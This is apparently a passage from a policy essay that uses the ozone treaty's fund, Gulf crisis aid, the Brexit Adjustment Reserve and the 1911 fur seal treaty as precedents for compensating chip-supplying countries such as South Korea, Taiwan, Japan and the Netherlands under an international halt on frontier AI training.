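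China later ran its own HFC-23 scheme, which paid less and covered only factories that already existed when it began. According to Inside Climate News (2021), official reports credited the scheme with eliminating 98% of emissions from eleven participating producers. Yet almost 16,000 tons a year were still being emitted worldwide, and experts thought a considerable part probably came from China. The gap between reported and measured emissions was still unexplained in November 2026, when treaty members encouraged countries to share more data voluntarily.

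The Multilateral Fund limited the incentive to overbuild by refusing to pay for CFC capacity that companies installed after July 1995. It set later cut-off dates for HCFCs and HFCs. In 2013, it offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, on the condition that China also retire its unused capacity (ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013)). Producers had to dismantle their production lines and could not switch them to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals.

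A cut-off date did not stop countries from expanding production of the next chemical that the treaty would ban. Many producers had moved from CFCs to HCFCs, and the fund then paid to close the HCFC plants. A similar problem could arise if SK Hynix accepted payment under an AI halt to close HBM lines, then built more lines for another kind of memory that AI companies learned to use instead.

For chips, the cut-off would have to come before companies expected compensation. One candidate is 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown. SK Hynix's Yongin factory, already under construction, would count, but factories announced later would not. That date would be fairer to South Korea than using 2025 sales, and it would give companies no reason to build factories just to be paid for closing them.

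### What persuaded countries to join

By June 2004, 187 countries had joined the Protocol, about 70% of them developing countries. The fund is the most obvious reason China and India joined. They asked for money, made their membership conditional on it, and joined soon after donors agreed. But the fund appeared at about the same time as two other strong incentives, so the growth in membership does not show how much each contributed.

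The first was trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They later also banned imports of some products containing CFCs. These rules limited what a non-member could gain by taking over business that members had given up. India exported around 60% of its output of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1998, according to Kelly. By then, most of its potential customers belonged to the treaty, so India would have lost many of those sales by staying outside.

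The restrictions probably mattered less to China and India in 1990, because both could make their own CFCs and had enormous home markets. They would have mattered more to a smaller economy that exported refrigerators, cars or electronics, such as South Korea. The treaty classified South Korea as a developing country, but it agreed not to ask the fund for money. It still joined the treaty in 1992, and in 2007 it remained one of the world's leading CFC producers. Access to export markets and the later deadline for developing countries seem more likely than compensation to explain why it joined.

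Cheap substitutes made both the fund's money and the threat of trade restrictions more effective. The World Bank's 1993 World Development Report, which Kelly cites, pointed out that no economy depended heavily on ozone-depleting chemicals and that industry could replace many of them at modest cost. If substitutes had cost ten times as much, donors might not have been willing to pay, and trade restrictions might not have been enough to make other countries join.

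Rich countries also had good reason to act without payment. UNEP estimated that the treaty would prevent about $460 billion of damage to fisheries, agriculture and materials, as well as more than 20 million cases of skin cancer. Kelly mentions economists, including Scott Barrett, who argued that the wealthiest CFC producers would have benefited from cutting back even without enforcement. Rich countries could also afford to pay others to follow. No single cause explains the treaty's membership, but the fund was probably most important for China and India, whose absence would have done the most harm.

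### Taiwan's position

Taiwan could not join the Protocol because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It therefore could not receive money from the fund or vote on its rules. It complied anyway at its own expense, banning the production and import of CFCs from 1996, the deadline for developed countries.

Taiwan had a strong commercial reason to comply, because its electronics companies used CFCs to clean circuit boards and sold much of their output to members of the treaty. The Protocol lets members trade with a non-member they judge to be in full compliance, but the text refers to a "State," which made Taiwan's legal position awkward. Substitute cleaning methods were available, so obeying rules it had no part in writing cost Taiwan much less than losing its markets would have.

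This is a precedent for MIRI's suggestion that Taiwan follow an AI agreement without formally joining, but not for how Taiwan would be paid. Other countries could credibly threaten to stop trading in Taiwan's CFCs because nobody needed them, but they do need its chips. Taiwan could also clean circuit boards another way, but it could not easily replace the 2.7% of GDP that a severe hardware cap might cost it.

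### The same rules applied to chips

None of the four main chip supplier countries received money from the fund. Japan and the Netherlands paid into it, South Korea did not draw on it, and Taiwan was outside the treaty. Precedents for paying richer allies must come from elsewhere, such as the Gulf crisis of 1990.

Companies in rich countries lost their CFC business too, but the fund paid them nothing. They could develop substitutes, patent them and sell them to former CFC customers around the world. The fund helped them by paying developing countries to adopt new technology, most of which came from chemical companies in rich countries. Environmental groups complained that some of the World Bank's expert advisers had close ties to those companies.

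A chip company would have a harder time finding a substitute product than CFC producers did. People still wanted refrigeration after the CFC ban, so there was demand for other refrigerants, whereas a halt on frontier training is meant to end that training altogether. Under a training-only halt, TSMC might still sell most of the affected capacity for inference, putting it in a position somewhat like that of a Western chemical company in 1990. Under a hardware shutdown, it would have no comparable market to move into.

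The difference in scale is enormous. A training-only halt could cost South Korea about $75 billion a year, by the earlier estimate.

| Payment under the ozone treaty | Amount | How soon South Korea would lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| Closing India's CFC production | $82 million | 10 hours |
| Closing China's CFC production | $150 million | 18 hours |
| Closing China's HCFC production | up to $385 million | 2 days |
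| The fund's budget for 2027–2029 | $695 million | 3 days |
| All contributions by 2019 | more than $4 billion | about 3 weeks |

Doubling the older payments to allow for inflation would barely narrow the gap, which is even wider as a share of GDP. China's $15 million a year was about 0.001% of its GDP in 1999, while South Korea would lose about 4% of its GDP. Even the Netherlands, which might lose only 0.2% of GDP under the same halt, would need about ten times as much in the first year as the fund will have for all its recipients in an average year.

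The fund's rules would reduce South Korea's claim considerably. They cover idle factories but have no category for a fall in the price of what a company still sells. Lower prices account for 39 trillion of the 70 trillion won of revenue that SK Hynix might lose each year under a training-only halt. A committee that followed the indicative list would start with the other 31 trillion and then deduct savings and payments from customers. If it also applied the foreign-ownership rule, it would pay for about half of SK Hynix's remaining loss and about 30% of TSMC's.

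South Korea might reject such a claim as too small, since it would still bear most of the loss. But the rules would make the claim easier for payers to accept, and would avoid compensating foreign shareholders or guaranteeing the exceptional memory prices of 2026. Because the list was only indicative, negotiators could add partial protection against a price collapse and keep the other rules.

Copying the London clause that linked obligations to money would be more dangerous. A developing country that kept making CFCs for another year because donors were late did some extra damage to the ozone layer. But if South Korea resumed selling memory for frontier training because Congress had not paid, a developer could use those chips to train a new model within months. Payers would therefore have good reason to refuse South Korea that right, which would give South Korea good reason to demand the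 money in advance.

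## The Gulf crisis of 1990 and the Brexit reserve: paying allies for uneven losses

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade with both. The embargo hurt some of the countries enforcing it far more than others. Turkey shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. Jordan lost its main trading partner and its cheap oil, and Egypt lost the wages its workers had been sending home from Iraq and Kuwait. Within weeks, the United States was collecting money for all three.

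Thirty years later, the European Union set up a fund for the members that Britain's departure hurt most. It divided the money by formula, whereas the donors of 1990 had chosen which countries to pay.

### A right to consult the Security Council

Under Article 50 of the United Nations Charter, countries that suffer economically from carrying out sanctions have the right to consult the Security Council about a solution, but the article does not guarantee them any money.

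Earlier claims had produced mixed results, according to the United Nations' *Economic assistance to States affected by the implementation of the Security Council* (1993). In 1967, Portugal demanded compensation for business its colony Mozambique had lost through sanctions on neighbouring Southern Rhodesia, and the Council did nothing. But in 1973 the Council sent a mission to work out what new transport links Zambia needed, and donors covered that year's capital costs in full.

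Twenty-one countries, from Jordan to Uruguay, applied for help over the Gulf crisis and estimated their combined losses at more than $30 billion. A committee examined each case and appealed to all governments to help. In March 1991, the 21 countries jointly complained that the response had fallen well short of their needs.

When the Secretary-General asked for proposals in 1993, several governments wanted a compensation fund, which some proposed to finance like peacekeeping. Others replied that nobody has a right to compensation for meeting an international obligation. They also warned that the Council might be unable to act if it had to find the money first. That warning also applies to an AI halt, because a rule that every supplier must be paid before the halt begins would let a dispute about money delay it.

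UN officials developed a careful way to measure losses. They counted exports that a country could not sell elsewhere, minus the imported materials it no longer had to buy. For imports that a country could replace, they counted only the lost discount. If Jordan had bought Iraqi oil at $15 a barrel and then paid $25 elsewhere (invented prices), its loss would have been $10 a barrel. They also tried to separate the effects of the embargo from those of the wider crisis, such as higher oil prices, but found this difficult. A claim for losses from lower memory prices after an AI halt would raise the same problem.

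### A donors' club run by the US Treasury

Most of the money came through the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which President George H. W. Bush set up in September 1990. The US Treasury chaired and staffed it, and any country that gave aid could join. A British minister told the House of Lords that the group had no connection with the United Nations (Hansard, 1991). A month later, the same minister said that moving the group to the UN would serve "no useful purpose" (Hansard, 1991).

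The group worked quickly. On 30 August, four weeks after the invasion, the Treasury official Charles Dallara tentatively estimated that Egypt, Jordan and Turkey would need $9.1 billion by the end of 1991, according to a memo in the World Bank's *Liaison files: Gulf crisis* (1990). By 5 November, donors had committed $10.4 billion to the three countries (Hansard, 1990).

They saved time partly by relaxing their usual conditions. The World Bank had been delaying loans to Turkey because the government had not met the loan terms, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted Egypt to raise energy prices. Japan's vice finance minister pressed both institutions to be flexible. American officials suggested that aid for the rest of 1990 need not carry strict conditions.

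Quick estimates of the losses were also rough. In September 1990, Egypt and Jordan announced losses much higher than earlier figures, according to *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) in MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern oil and finance. A year later, the World Bank found that the hardest-hit countries had lost substantially less in 1990 than early projections suggested, according to the newsletter's *Effects of Gulf Crisis not as Severe as First Expected* (1991). Donors who had paid the first claims in full would therefore have paid too much.

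*Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, testimony by Conahan (1991) for Congress's auditors, gives the best breakdown of the donors. It covers economic aid from America's allies up to May 1991.

| $ billion | Pledged | Of which for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey | Paid | Share of pledge paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | 9.8 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 68% |
| European Community and its members | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 38% |
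| Japan | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Others | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 34% |
| Total | 16.1 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 55% |

The Gulf states had the most to fear from Iraq, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also earned more from oil because the embargo raised prices and shut out two competitors, Iraq and Kuwait. If a hardware cap raised cloud rents, the cloud companies that profited would be a similar source of money to compensate chip suppliers.

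According to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), donors had paid $10.6 billion of the $16.2 billion in economic aid they had pledged by October 1991, or 65%. Allies had also pledged about $54 billion towards America's military costs, and by mid-November they had paid 94% of it. The United States organised both collections and received the money pledged to it sooner, though the comparison is slightly unfair because some of the economic aid consisted of project loans that pay out slowly.

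Even the military pledges caused arguments, because nobody appears to have signed a formal agreement. American officials thought Japan had promised them $9 billion, but Japan said the money was for the whole multinational force. The yen also fell before Japan's parliament approved the payment, which cut its dollar value to about $8.5 billion. South Korea, then a donor, had a similar dispute with Washington over $30 million. A supplier country that was promised compensation for a halt would want a signed document naming the recipient and the currency.

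### What Egypt, Jordan and Turkey received

Egypt and Turkey, which received so much aid from the donors, were not among the 21 countries that applied under Article 50 of the UN Charter. Egypt sent one of the largest Arab contingents to the coalition against Iraq, and Turkey let American aircraft attack from its bases.

The $4.7 billion pledged to other countries followed a similar pattern. The recipients included Bangladesh, Morocco, Pakistan and Syria, which had all sent troops. India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka are not on the auditors' list of recipients, although the World Bank had counted them among ten countries that the crisis hit especially hard. They had to rely largely on other aid and on loans from international lenders.

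The embargo probably damaged Jordan more than any other country, but the Jordanian government was sympathetic to Iraq and stayed out of the coalition. In late August, American officials still had not decided what to do for Jordan. It eventually received about $1.3 billion from the group between 1990 and 1992, and creditors granted it $1.2 billion of debt relief in 1992. Yemen did worse after it voted against the use of force and the United States cut its aid. Saudi Arabia had already withdrawn the privileges of Yemeni workers, hundreds of thousands of whom went home.

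The help took different forms. Turkey received about $2.2 billion in official grants in 1991, much of it as Saudi oil and cash from the Gulf. Saudi Arabia gave Egypt $1.5 billion in loans and grants, according to *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) from MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East. MERIP's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991) shows that only a fifth of Germany's $659 million package for Egypt was a new grant, with $135 million for imports. The rest was a cheap loan of $159 million and $365 million of older loans that Germany had blocked because Egypt was behind on its debts.

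A subsidised loan is worth much less to the borrower than its face value. Suppose Egypt borrowed $100 million at 2% interest, instead of the 8% it would otherwise have paid, and repaid it in equal instalments over 20 years. Its repayments of $6.1 million a year would have a present value of $60 million at 8%, so the loan would be worth as much as a $40 million gift. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan can already borrow cheaply, so subsidised loans would be worth even less to them.

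The United States paid Egypt mainly by cancelling about $7 billion of military debt. A British government file, *Gulf crisis sharing the financial burden* (FCO, 1990), predicted that this would have "little immediate cash flow benefit." The cancellation did help Egypt in the long run, especially after other governments agreed in May 1991 to cut about half of what Egypt owed them. Washington could not compensate allies for an AI halt this way, because none of the four main chip suppliers owes it a comparable debt.

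This aid covered only part of the losses countries claimed. If every dollar pledged outside the three favoured countries had gone to Article 50 applicants, they and Jordan would have received about $6 billion, or a fifth of their claimed losses. The $6 billion excludes debt relief and loans from international lenders, but many of those loans came from existing programmes, and the United Nations could not work out how much of the lending was extra.

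### The Brexit reserve's formula

EU leaders agreed on a Brexit Adjustment Reserve of €5 billion in July 2020, five months before the EU and Britain settled the trade terms that would determine most of the damage, so the amount was a political choice rather than an estimate of losses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1755* (2021) created the reserve in October 2021, when the amount was €5.47 billion after adjusting for inflation since 2018.

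The law divided this money into three parts:

- 83%, or €4.54 billion, followed trade with Britain.
- 12%, or €656 million, followed the value of fish that each country's boats had caught in British waters, with more for fleets that depended on those waters heavily.
- 5%, or €274 million, followed the population of coastal regions facing Britain.

Countries that depended more on British trade received more, and richer countries received less. In simplified form, each country's claim on the trade money was:

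*trade score = share of EU trade with Britain × (dependence on that trade)^0.75 ÷ income per person*

The last two terms are relative to the EU average, so a country with average dependence and average income keeps its original trade share. The power of 0.75 softens the effect of dependence, so a country that depends on British trade twice as much as average has its score multiplied by about 1.7 rather than 2.

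Before Brexit, Ireland accounted for about 10% of the EU's trade with Britain. It depended on that trade roughly five times as much as the average member, and its income per person was about 1.5 times the average. Its score was:

*10 × 5^0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 22*

Germany had about 20% of the trade, but its dependence was 0.8 times the average and its income 1.2 times, which gave it a score of 14. Ireland had half as much trade as Germany but a much larger claim. By rough figures, the scores of all 27 members add up to about 110, so Ireland would get a fifth of the trade money, or around €900 million. Its actual allocation from all three parts was €1.165 billion, or 21% of the reserve and about €240 per person. The Netherlands was allocated €886 million, or about €50 per person.

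The recipients also paid for the reserve, because members finance the EU budget roughly in proportion to their national income. Germany has about a quarter of the EU's national income, so it contributed around €1.4 billion and could get back at most €647 million. The Netherlands contributed about €300 million and could get back up to €886 million. A chip fund that collected money from Japan and the Netherlands would also have to be judged by what each country received minus what it contributed.

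Governments bargained over the formula instead of the individual payments. The European Commission's first version of the formula had no coastal part and would have given Ireland 25% of the money and France 10%. In the final law, Ireland's share was 21% and France's was 13%. Choosing the weights still involved discretion, but once members agreed on them, nobody had to lobby for money every year.

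### Money that members did not need for Brexit

In March 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, accepted that the reserve gave governments flexibility but thought its design created uncertainties and risks, according to EU Reporter's *EU auditors highlight risks of Brexit Adjustment Reserve* (2021). The Commission wanted to pay 80% of the money in advance. Governments would not have to give details of their plans, and the Commission could not evaluate the spending before the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors puzzled by Brexit reserve fund* (2021). Tony Murphy, a member of the court, warned that governments might choose "suboptimal or ineligible measures," the American radio station WSAU reported. Governments would have to repay any money spent on ineligible measures.

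The final law kept the large advance but spread it over three years. It also retained an important safeguard:

*payment = the smaller of the formula share and the eligible costs*

The formula therefore set a limit, and a government could keep only what it had spent on dealing with Brexit between 2020 and 2023. If some members left money unused, the Commission could give it to members whose eligible costs exceeded their shares.

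The Brexit reserve offered several governments much more than they needed, or at least more than they wanted to spend on Brexit. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the EU let members move their Brexit money into energy projects. France moved €504 million, more than two thirds of its allocation, and the Netherlands moved €280 million, almost a third. In 2024, the EU cut the reserve by another €584 million to help pay for other priorities.

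These transfers suggest that the formula matched the damage poorly. It used trade figures from before Brexit, which show how exposed a country was but not how much business it lost. Alternatively, governments may have found it hard to prove that a cost came from Brexit rather than the pandemic, and energy projects were an easier way to use the money. In either case, France had received far more under the formula than it could readily spend on the reserve's purpose.

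The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget flexibility* (2025) recommended replacing most single-purpose reserves with one instrument for all unforeseen events. This would simplify the EU budget, but it would be a bad model for chip compensation because South Korea would not want its payments to compete with spending on floods and wars. The same audit found that some of the EU's flexible funds ran out every year as new emergencies arose.

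### Dividing a fund among chip producers

A formula based on exposure could badly misdirect compensation for an AI halt, because the design of the halt determines who loses. The table divides a $16 billion fund in proportion to the sales that each country's main chip companies would lose in a hardware shutdown, a reasonable measure of how much they depend on AI. It compares these payments with the earlier estimates of first-year losses if governments only capped chip production at its current level.

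| | Share of AI-related sales | Payment by formula, $ billion | Income lost under the cap, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 12.1 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 13% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 7% | 1.1 | about 8 |
| Japan | 5% | 0.7 | about 8 |

South Korea and Taiwan would get almost nine tenths of the money without losing any existing sales, while the Netherlands would recover about a seventh of its loss. The EU's adjustment for dependence would make this worse, since South Korea depends on AI sales the most. The EU's limit on payments would help if unused money were transferred, because South Korea could not show eligible costs and most of its share would go to the Netherlands and Japan. A simpler solution would be for negotiators to agree on separate weights for each kind of halt before they knew which kind governments would choose.

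Discretionary payment would avoid this mistake, since donors could see that ASML had lost orders and SK Hynix had not. It could also reflect bargaining power, so a group like the one in 1990 might pay the Netherlands more than it lost. Taiwan could benefit too, because an informal group of donors, unlike the ozone treaty's fund, can pay anyone it chooses.

The danger is that donors reward usefulness and loyalty. Egypt and Turkey received prompt help because the coalition needed them, while Jordan waited and Yemen lost aid. South Korea would bear most of the losses under a training-only halt, but it depends on American troops for its defence. It might therefore find it hard to threaten Washington, and could recover a smaller share of its loss than the Netherlands. A Korean government that criticised how the United States ran the halt would also have to worry about next year's payment.

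Discretion also gives governments that support the halt a reason to hide their support, if donors pay the most to whichever countries seem most likely to refuse. A fund could limit this by dividing most of its money according to measured losses and keeping a reserve for difficult cases. But suppliers would know about the reserve and compete for it, so it would have to be small enough that holding out was seldom worth the delay.

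### When payments end before the restrictions do

Donors lost interest in the Gulf crisis soon after the war. In March 1991, World Bank and IMF staff suggested linking future aid to economic reform. They also discussed a permanent development bank for the Middle East but doubted that governments could agree on one soon, according to a note in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1991). That December, the United Nations Development Programme asked donors to finance a longer recovery plan. It became clear that they would not provide more money, and the agency closed its Gulf task force two months later.

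The embargo on Iraq lasted until 2003. Jordan resumed buying cheap Iraqi oil in 1991, and the committee that supervised the sanctions merely took note. Turkish lorry drivers brought Iraqi diesel across the border for years, and the United States knowingly tolerated this. In effect, Jordan and Turkey received part of their compensation as permission to break the embargo. Allowing similar breaches of an AI halt could be riskier, because a few large shipments of processors might be enough for a forbidden training run, whereas a few lorryloads of diesel did not allow Iraq to rebuild its army.

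A short scheme might still cover much of what a supplier loses. Suppose a country loses $100 billion in the first year of a halt, and the loss shrinks by a quarter every year as workers and factories find other business. It would lose $400 billion in total, with $273 billion, or 68%, coming in the first four years, which is about as long as the period whose costs the Brexit reserve covered. UN officials preferred to assess losses over only six months to a year, partly because countries find new markets. If the country's loss did not shrink, four years of payments would cover a tenth of its losses from a 40-year halt.

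However, a supplier might still be tempted to break the agreement after its losses had shrunk. As old processors wore out, a developer outside the halt would pay more for new ones, so the supplier could gain more by cheating in year 15 than in year 2. By then, its workers would have other jobs, and it would receive almost nothing under a formula based on losses. Payers would have to keep offering the supplier benefits they could withdraw if it cheated, even after its economy had recovered.

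## The 1911 fur seal treaty: a share of the permitted harvest

The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 gave countries a lasting reason to comply. Canada and Japan stopped hunting seals at sea in return for a share of each year's harvest on American and Russian islands. Apart from an advance at the start, the payments came from the sealing that remained legal, so no government had to budget new money every year.

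### How hunting at sea ruined the herds

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open ocean but breed on a few islands. In 1911, the United States owned the most important of these, the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea. Russia owned the Commander Islands, and Japan owned Robben Island, near Sakhalin. Because each bull mates with many females, hunters on land can kill surplus young males without reducing the number of births.

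Hunters at sea shot whatever seals they found. A large share of their catch was female, according to *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965* (Riley, 1967), and the pups died unborn or starved on the islands. Many other seals were shot but sank before the crew could reach them. Sealers still brought home almost a million skins taken at sea between 1868 and 1909. The Pribilof herd shrank from more than 2 million seals in 1870 to 132,279 in 1910, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Fur-Seal Skin Sales* (1922).

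The United States first tried to stop sealing at sea on its own. It seized sealing ships, most of them Canadian, but an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no authority over seals more than three miles from shore. The tribunal wrote its own rules to protect the herd, but they failed because they had no sound scientific basis, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. The catch at sea doubled in 1894 to a record of nearly 62,000 seals. In 1897, Congress banned American citizens from sealing at sea, which left more seals for Canadian and Japanese crews.

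By 1911, the catch at sea had fallen to 12,671 skins and the harvest on the Pribilofs to 12,006, both small fractions of their earlier peaks.

### The bargain

Britain signed the treaty for Canada, alongside the United States, Russia and Japan. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Convention for the Preservation and Protection of Fur Seals* (1911) reproduces the text. It bans sealing at sea throughout the North Pacific above the 30th parallel, except by indigenous people using canoes and no firearms. Hunting on land could continue, and the owners of the islands had to share the skins:

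| Where the seals were killed | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Russian islands | 0 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The shares applied to both the number of skins and their value, so an owner could not hand over only the worst ones.

The herds needed years to recover before they could produce a large harvest. To cover this period, the United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance and recovered the money later by keeping some of their skins. It also promised each country at least 1,000 skins in any year with a commercial harvest. If it stopped the harvest, it would pay each country $10,000 a year, which it could also recover later, with 4% interest. It would not owe these payments if the herd fell below 100,000 seals, so Canada and Japan shared the risk of a collapse.

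The owners still decided how many seals to kill, and an owner that killed very few would have little to share. Russia and Japan therefore agreed to kill at least 5% of their seals each year during the last ten years of the treaty's initial 15-year term, within a limit that protected young males. The United States accepted no such quota. In August 1912, Congress suspended commercial killing on the Pribilofs for five years, and Canada and Japan received only the $10,000 payments.

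### What one season paid

The 1918 season brought the first large harvest after the suspension. The government took 34,890 skins on the Pribilofs and sold almost all of them at five auctions. It deducted selling costs, such as dyeing, commission and freight, before dividing the money:

*payment to each partner = 15% × (auction receipts − selling costs)*

For the 9,100 skins sold in February 1920, this came to 15% × ($1,282,905 − $177,425), or about $165,800. The table applies the same calculation to the Department of Commerce's accounts for the whole season. The last auction also included skins from 1919, so the table divides its costs in proportion to sales.

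| Auction | Skins from 1918 | Receipts after costs, $ thousand | Canada's and Japan's shares, $ thousand each |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1919 | 4,277 | 239.1 | 35.9 |
| September 1919 | 9,055 | 679.0 | 101.8 |
| February 1920 | 9,100 | 1,105.5 | 165.8 |
| May 1920 | 5,740 | 332.0 | 49.8 |
| February 1921 | 6,690 | 137.3 | 20.6 |
| Total | 34,862 | 2,492.9 | 373.9 |

The season therefore earned Canada and Japan about $374,000 each. The United States kept $1.75 million, from which it had to pay for running the islands. Russia had no share in the American herd.

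Canada and Japan received only part of this in cash, because the United States first recovered about $258,000 from each of them for the advance, the annual payments and interest. They had repaid it in full by March 1920. By the start of 1922, each had received about $500,000 in cash over ten years, half of it before the 1918 harvest.

A share of sales also exposed Canada and Japan to changes in fashion and the economy. The average auction price fell from $141 a skin in February 1920 to $35 a year later. A fixed payment would have protected them from the slump, but the United States would have owed them the same amount when its own sealing income had collapsed.

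The payments went to governments, and the treaty did not require them to pass any money on to the crews who had lost their work.

### Why the members kept to it

Scott Barrett considers the treaty a rare success. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, he argues that the ban on hunting at sea gave the owners of the islands good reason to let the herds grow. While anyone could hunt at sea, a crew that spared a seal was probably leaving it for a rival. Once only the owners could hunt, a seal they spared would still be theirs the next year.

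Barrett also stresses a clause that let an unresolved violation end the whole agreement within nine months, but that clause comes from the treaty's 1957 successor. Under the 1911 treaty, no member could end the agreement for the first 15 years. After that, any member could end it for everyone with a year's notice. A country that left therefore couldn't count on the others to keep sparing seals that it could then catch. This matches the case in the earlier example where the halt collapses without the chipmaking country C, and the lowest payment C would accept is only its loss from joining.

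The 1911 treaty does not specify that a country caught cheating would lose its share. But the United States held the skins and would have gained by keeping them, so Canada and Japan had good reason to expect that it would withhold their shares if they cheated. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that side payments do almost nothing by themselves to sustain a treaty that its members must enforce. By this reasoning, the sealskins persuaded Canada and Japan to sign, and the prospect of losing them helped deter both countries from cheating.

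Cheating would not have paid well. In 1939, Japan was entitled to about 9,100 skins from the American harvest. To gain more by cheating, Japanese crews would have had to catch more than that every year, at their own expense, from a herd that their hunting would shrink. They would also have struggled to sell the skins, because treaty members could import only those that an owner of the islands had officially marked. Britain's other self-governing dominions accepted the import ban within two weeks of the signing, which closed the rest of the empire as a market.

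### Recovery, withdrawal and a second treaty

NOAA, the American ocean agency, puts the Pribilof herd's low point at 216,000 seals in 1912. The 1910 count of 132,279 was probably too low, since the herd could hardly have grown by more than 60% in two years. By 1921, the official estimate was 581,453. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* reports that the herd eventually reached about 1.5 million, about seven times its 1912 size. A later NOAA Fisheries estimate puts the peak at 2.2 million in the 1940s and early 1950s.

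Congress's five-year suspension of the land harvest helped the herd, but limiting that harvest had not been enough before the treaty. The Pribilof harvest fell from 102,617 skins in 1889 to 7,390 in 1893 and stayed far below its old level, yet the herd kept shrinking while hunting at sea continued.

Japan gave notice on 23 October 1940 that it would leave the treaty, which ended a year later. The US ambassador, Joseph Grew, sent Washington a translation of Japan's terms for a replacement (Grew, 1940, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Japan wanted to legalise hunting at sea, set the total number of seals in the North Pacific at 850,000, and stop sharing skins. Its officials had complained for years that the growing herds ate fish that Japanese fishermen could have caught.

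In June 1941, the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, suggested that Japan might also be retaliating because the United States had ended their commercial treaty, or might expect large profits from seals it had left alone for 30 years. He doubted the profits would be very large, because American import rules would probably keep the furs out. But he noted that Japan had been giving the same reasons for revising the fur seal treaty since long before the trade dispute.

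If Japan's complaint about fish was sincere, the formula had left out a real loss. Japan's 15% share yielded more as the harvest grew, but the number of seals eating fish grew too, and nobody had agreed on how to measure that damage. The trade dispute had also weakened Japan's incentive to stay in the treaty, because the United States had less trade left to cut off.

The Pacific war began less than seven weeks after the treaty ended, so its expiry is weak evidence about whether large-scale hunting at sea would have resumed in peacetime. Canada and the United States protected the Pribilof herd under a provisional agreement from 1942. They later joined Japan and the Soviet Union in the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957), which aimed for the largest harvest the herds could sustain. Canada and Japan again each received 15% of the American and Soviet harvests,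 although Japan had wanted in 1940 to abolish sharing. The question of hunting at sea remained open, and in 1969 the convention's commission was still recommending studies of it, according to a diplomatic note published by the Marine Mammal Commission.

The second treaty's payment formula did not protect Canada and Japan when the harvest shrank. From 1956 to 1968, the United States killed females as well as males, because its managers expected a smaller herd to produce more young and therefore larger harvests. Instead, the average yearly harvest of males fell from 71,500 in 1940–56 to 27,347 in 1972–81, according to *Management of northern fur seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981*. A 15% share of those averages would have fallen from about 10,700 male skins a year to 4,100. American management may not have been the main cause, since scientists also suspected that foreign trawlers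 were taking the seals' food, but Canada and Japan lost income either way. Commercial sealing on the Pribilofs ended when the treaty lapsed in 1984.

### When a share of the harvest is enough

The treaty paid those who stopped one activity out of the gains from another that remained permitted. This can leave everyone better off only if the ban adds more to the permitted harvest than it takes away from the forbidden one. Measured in skins, the combined share for Canada and Japan had to be at least

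*catch given up ÷ new land harvest*

for them to come out ahead, and no more than

*(new land harvest − old land harvest) ÷ new land harvest*

for the owners to come out ahead.

The treaty gave Canada and Japan 30% of the harvest. With the 1939 harvest of 60,473 skins, any share between 21% and 80% would have given both sides at least as many skins as they took in 1911. With the 1918 harvest, the range was 36% to 66%, so 30% gave Canada and Japan fewer skins than their crews had caught in 1911. In 1913, the government took only 2,406 skins, too few for any share to match both sides' 1911 catches. The 30% share did not exceed the 1911 catch at sea until 1930.

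This test is somewhat too strict, because sealing voyages were expensive while the shared skins cost Canada and Japan nothing to catch, and because both harvests would probably have kept falling without a treaty. Still, the figures explain why the advance was so important, and they show the limits of copying the scheme. If the land harvest had not grown, every skin given to Canada and Japan would have been a loss to the United States or Russia. It is far from certain that a halt would make tool AI more valuable in the same way.

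The bargain was also unusually easy to administer. Four governments controlled all the main breeding islands and nearly all the ships, so there was no large group of outsiders to bring in. Officials could count skins on the beach and look up their price in auction records, without having to estimate what Canadian crews would have earned without the treaty. India and its donors took four years to settle a similar question for CFCs.

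A sealing fleet large enough to damage the herd would have been hard to hide, although a few skins could still have gone undetected. A sealing voyage needed a ship, a port and a buyer. Members had agreed to close their ports to sealers and refuse unmarked skins, and any member's patrol could seize a sealing ship on the high seas, although only the ship's home country could try the crew.

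## Proposals to share revenue from permitted AI

A halt could copy the fur seal treaty by taxing the AI that stays legal and giving part of the revenue to countries that lose chip sales. No published proposal seems to do exactly this. The closest ones come from people who expected AI companies to become enormously rich and wanted to share the money more widely. An American charge on chip sales to China is the nearest working example, but the US government designed it to raise money for itself.

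### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company commits in advance to giving away part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed rates that work like income tax brackets, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy.

| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share it gives away |
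|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

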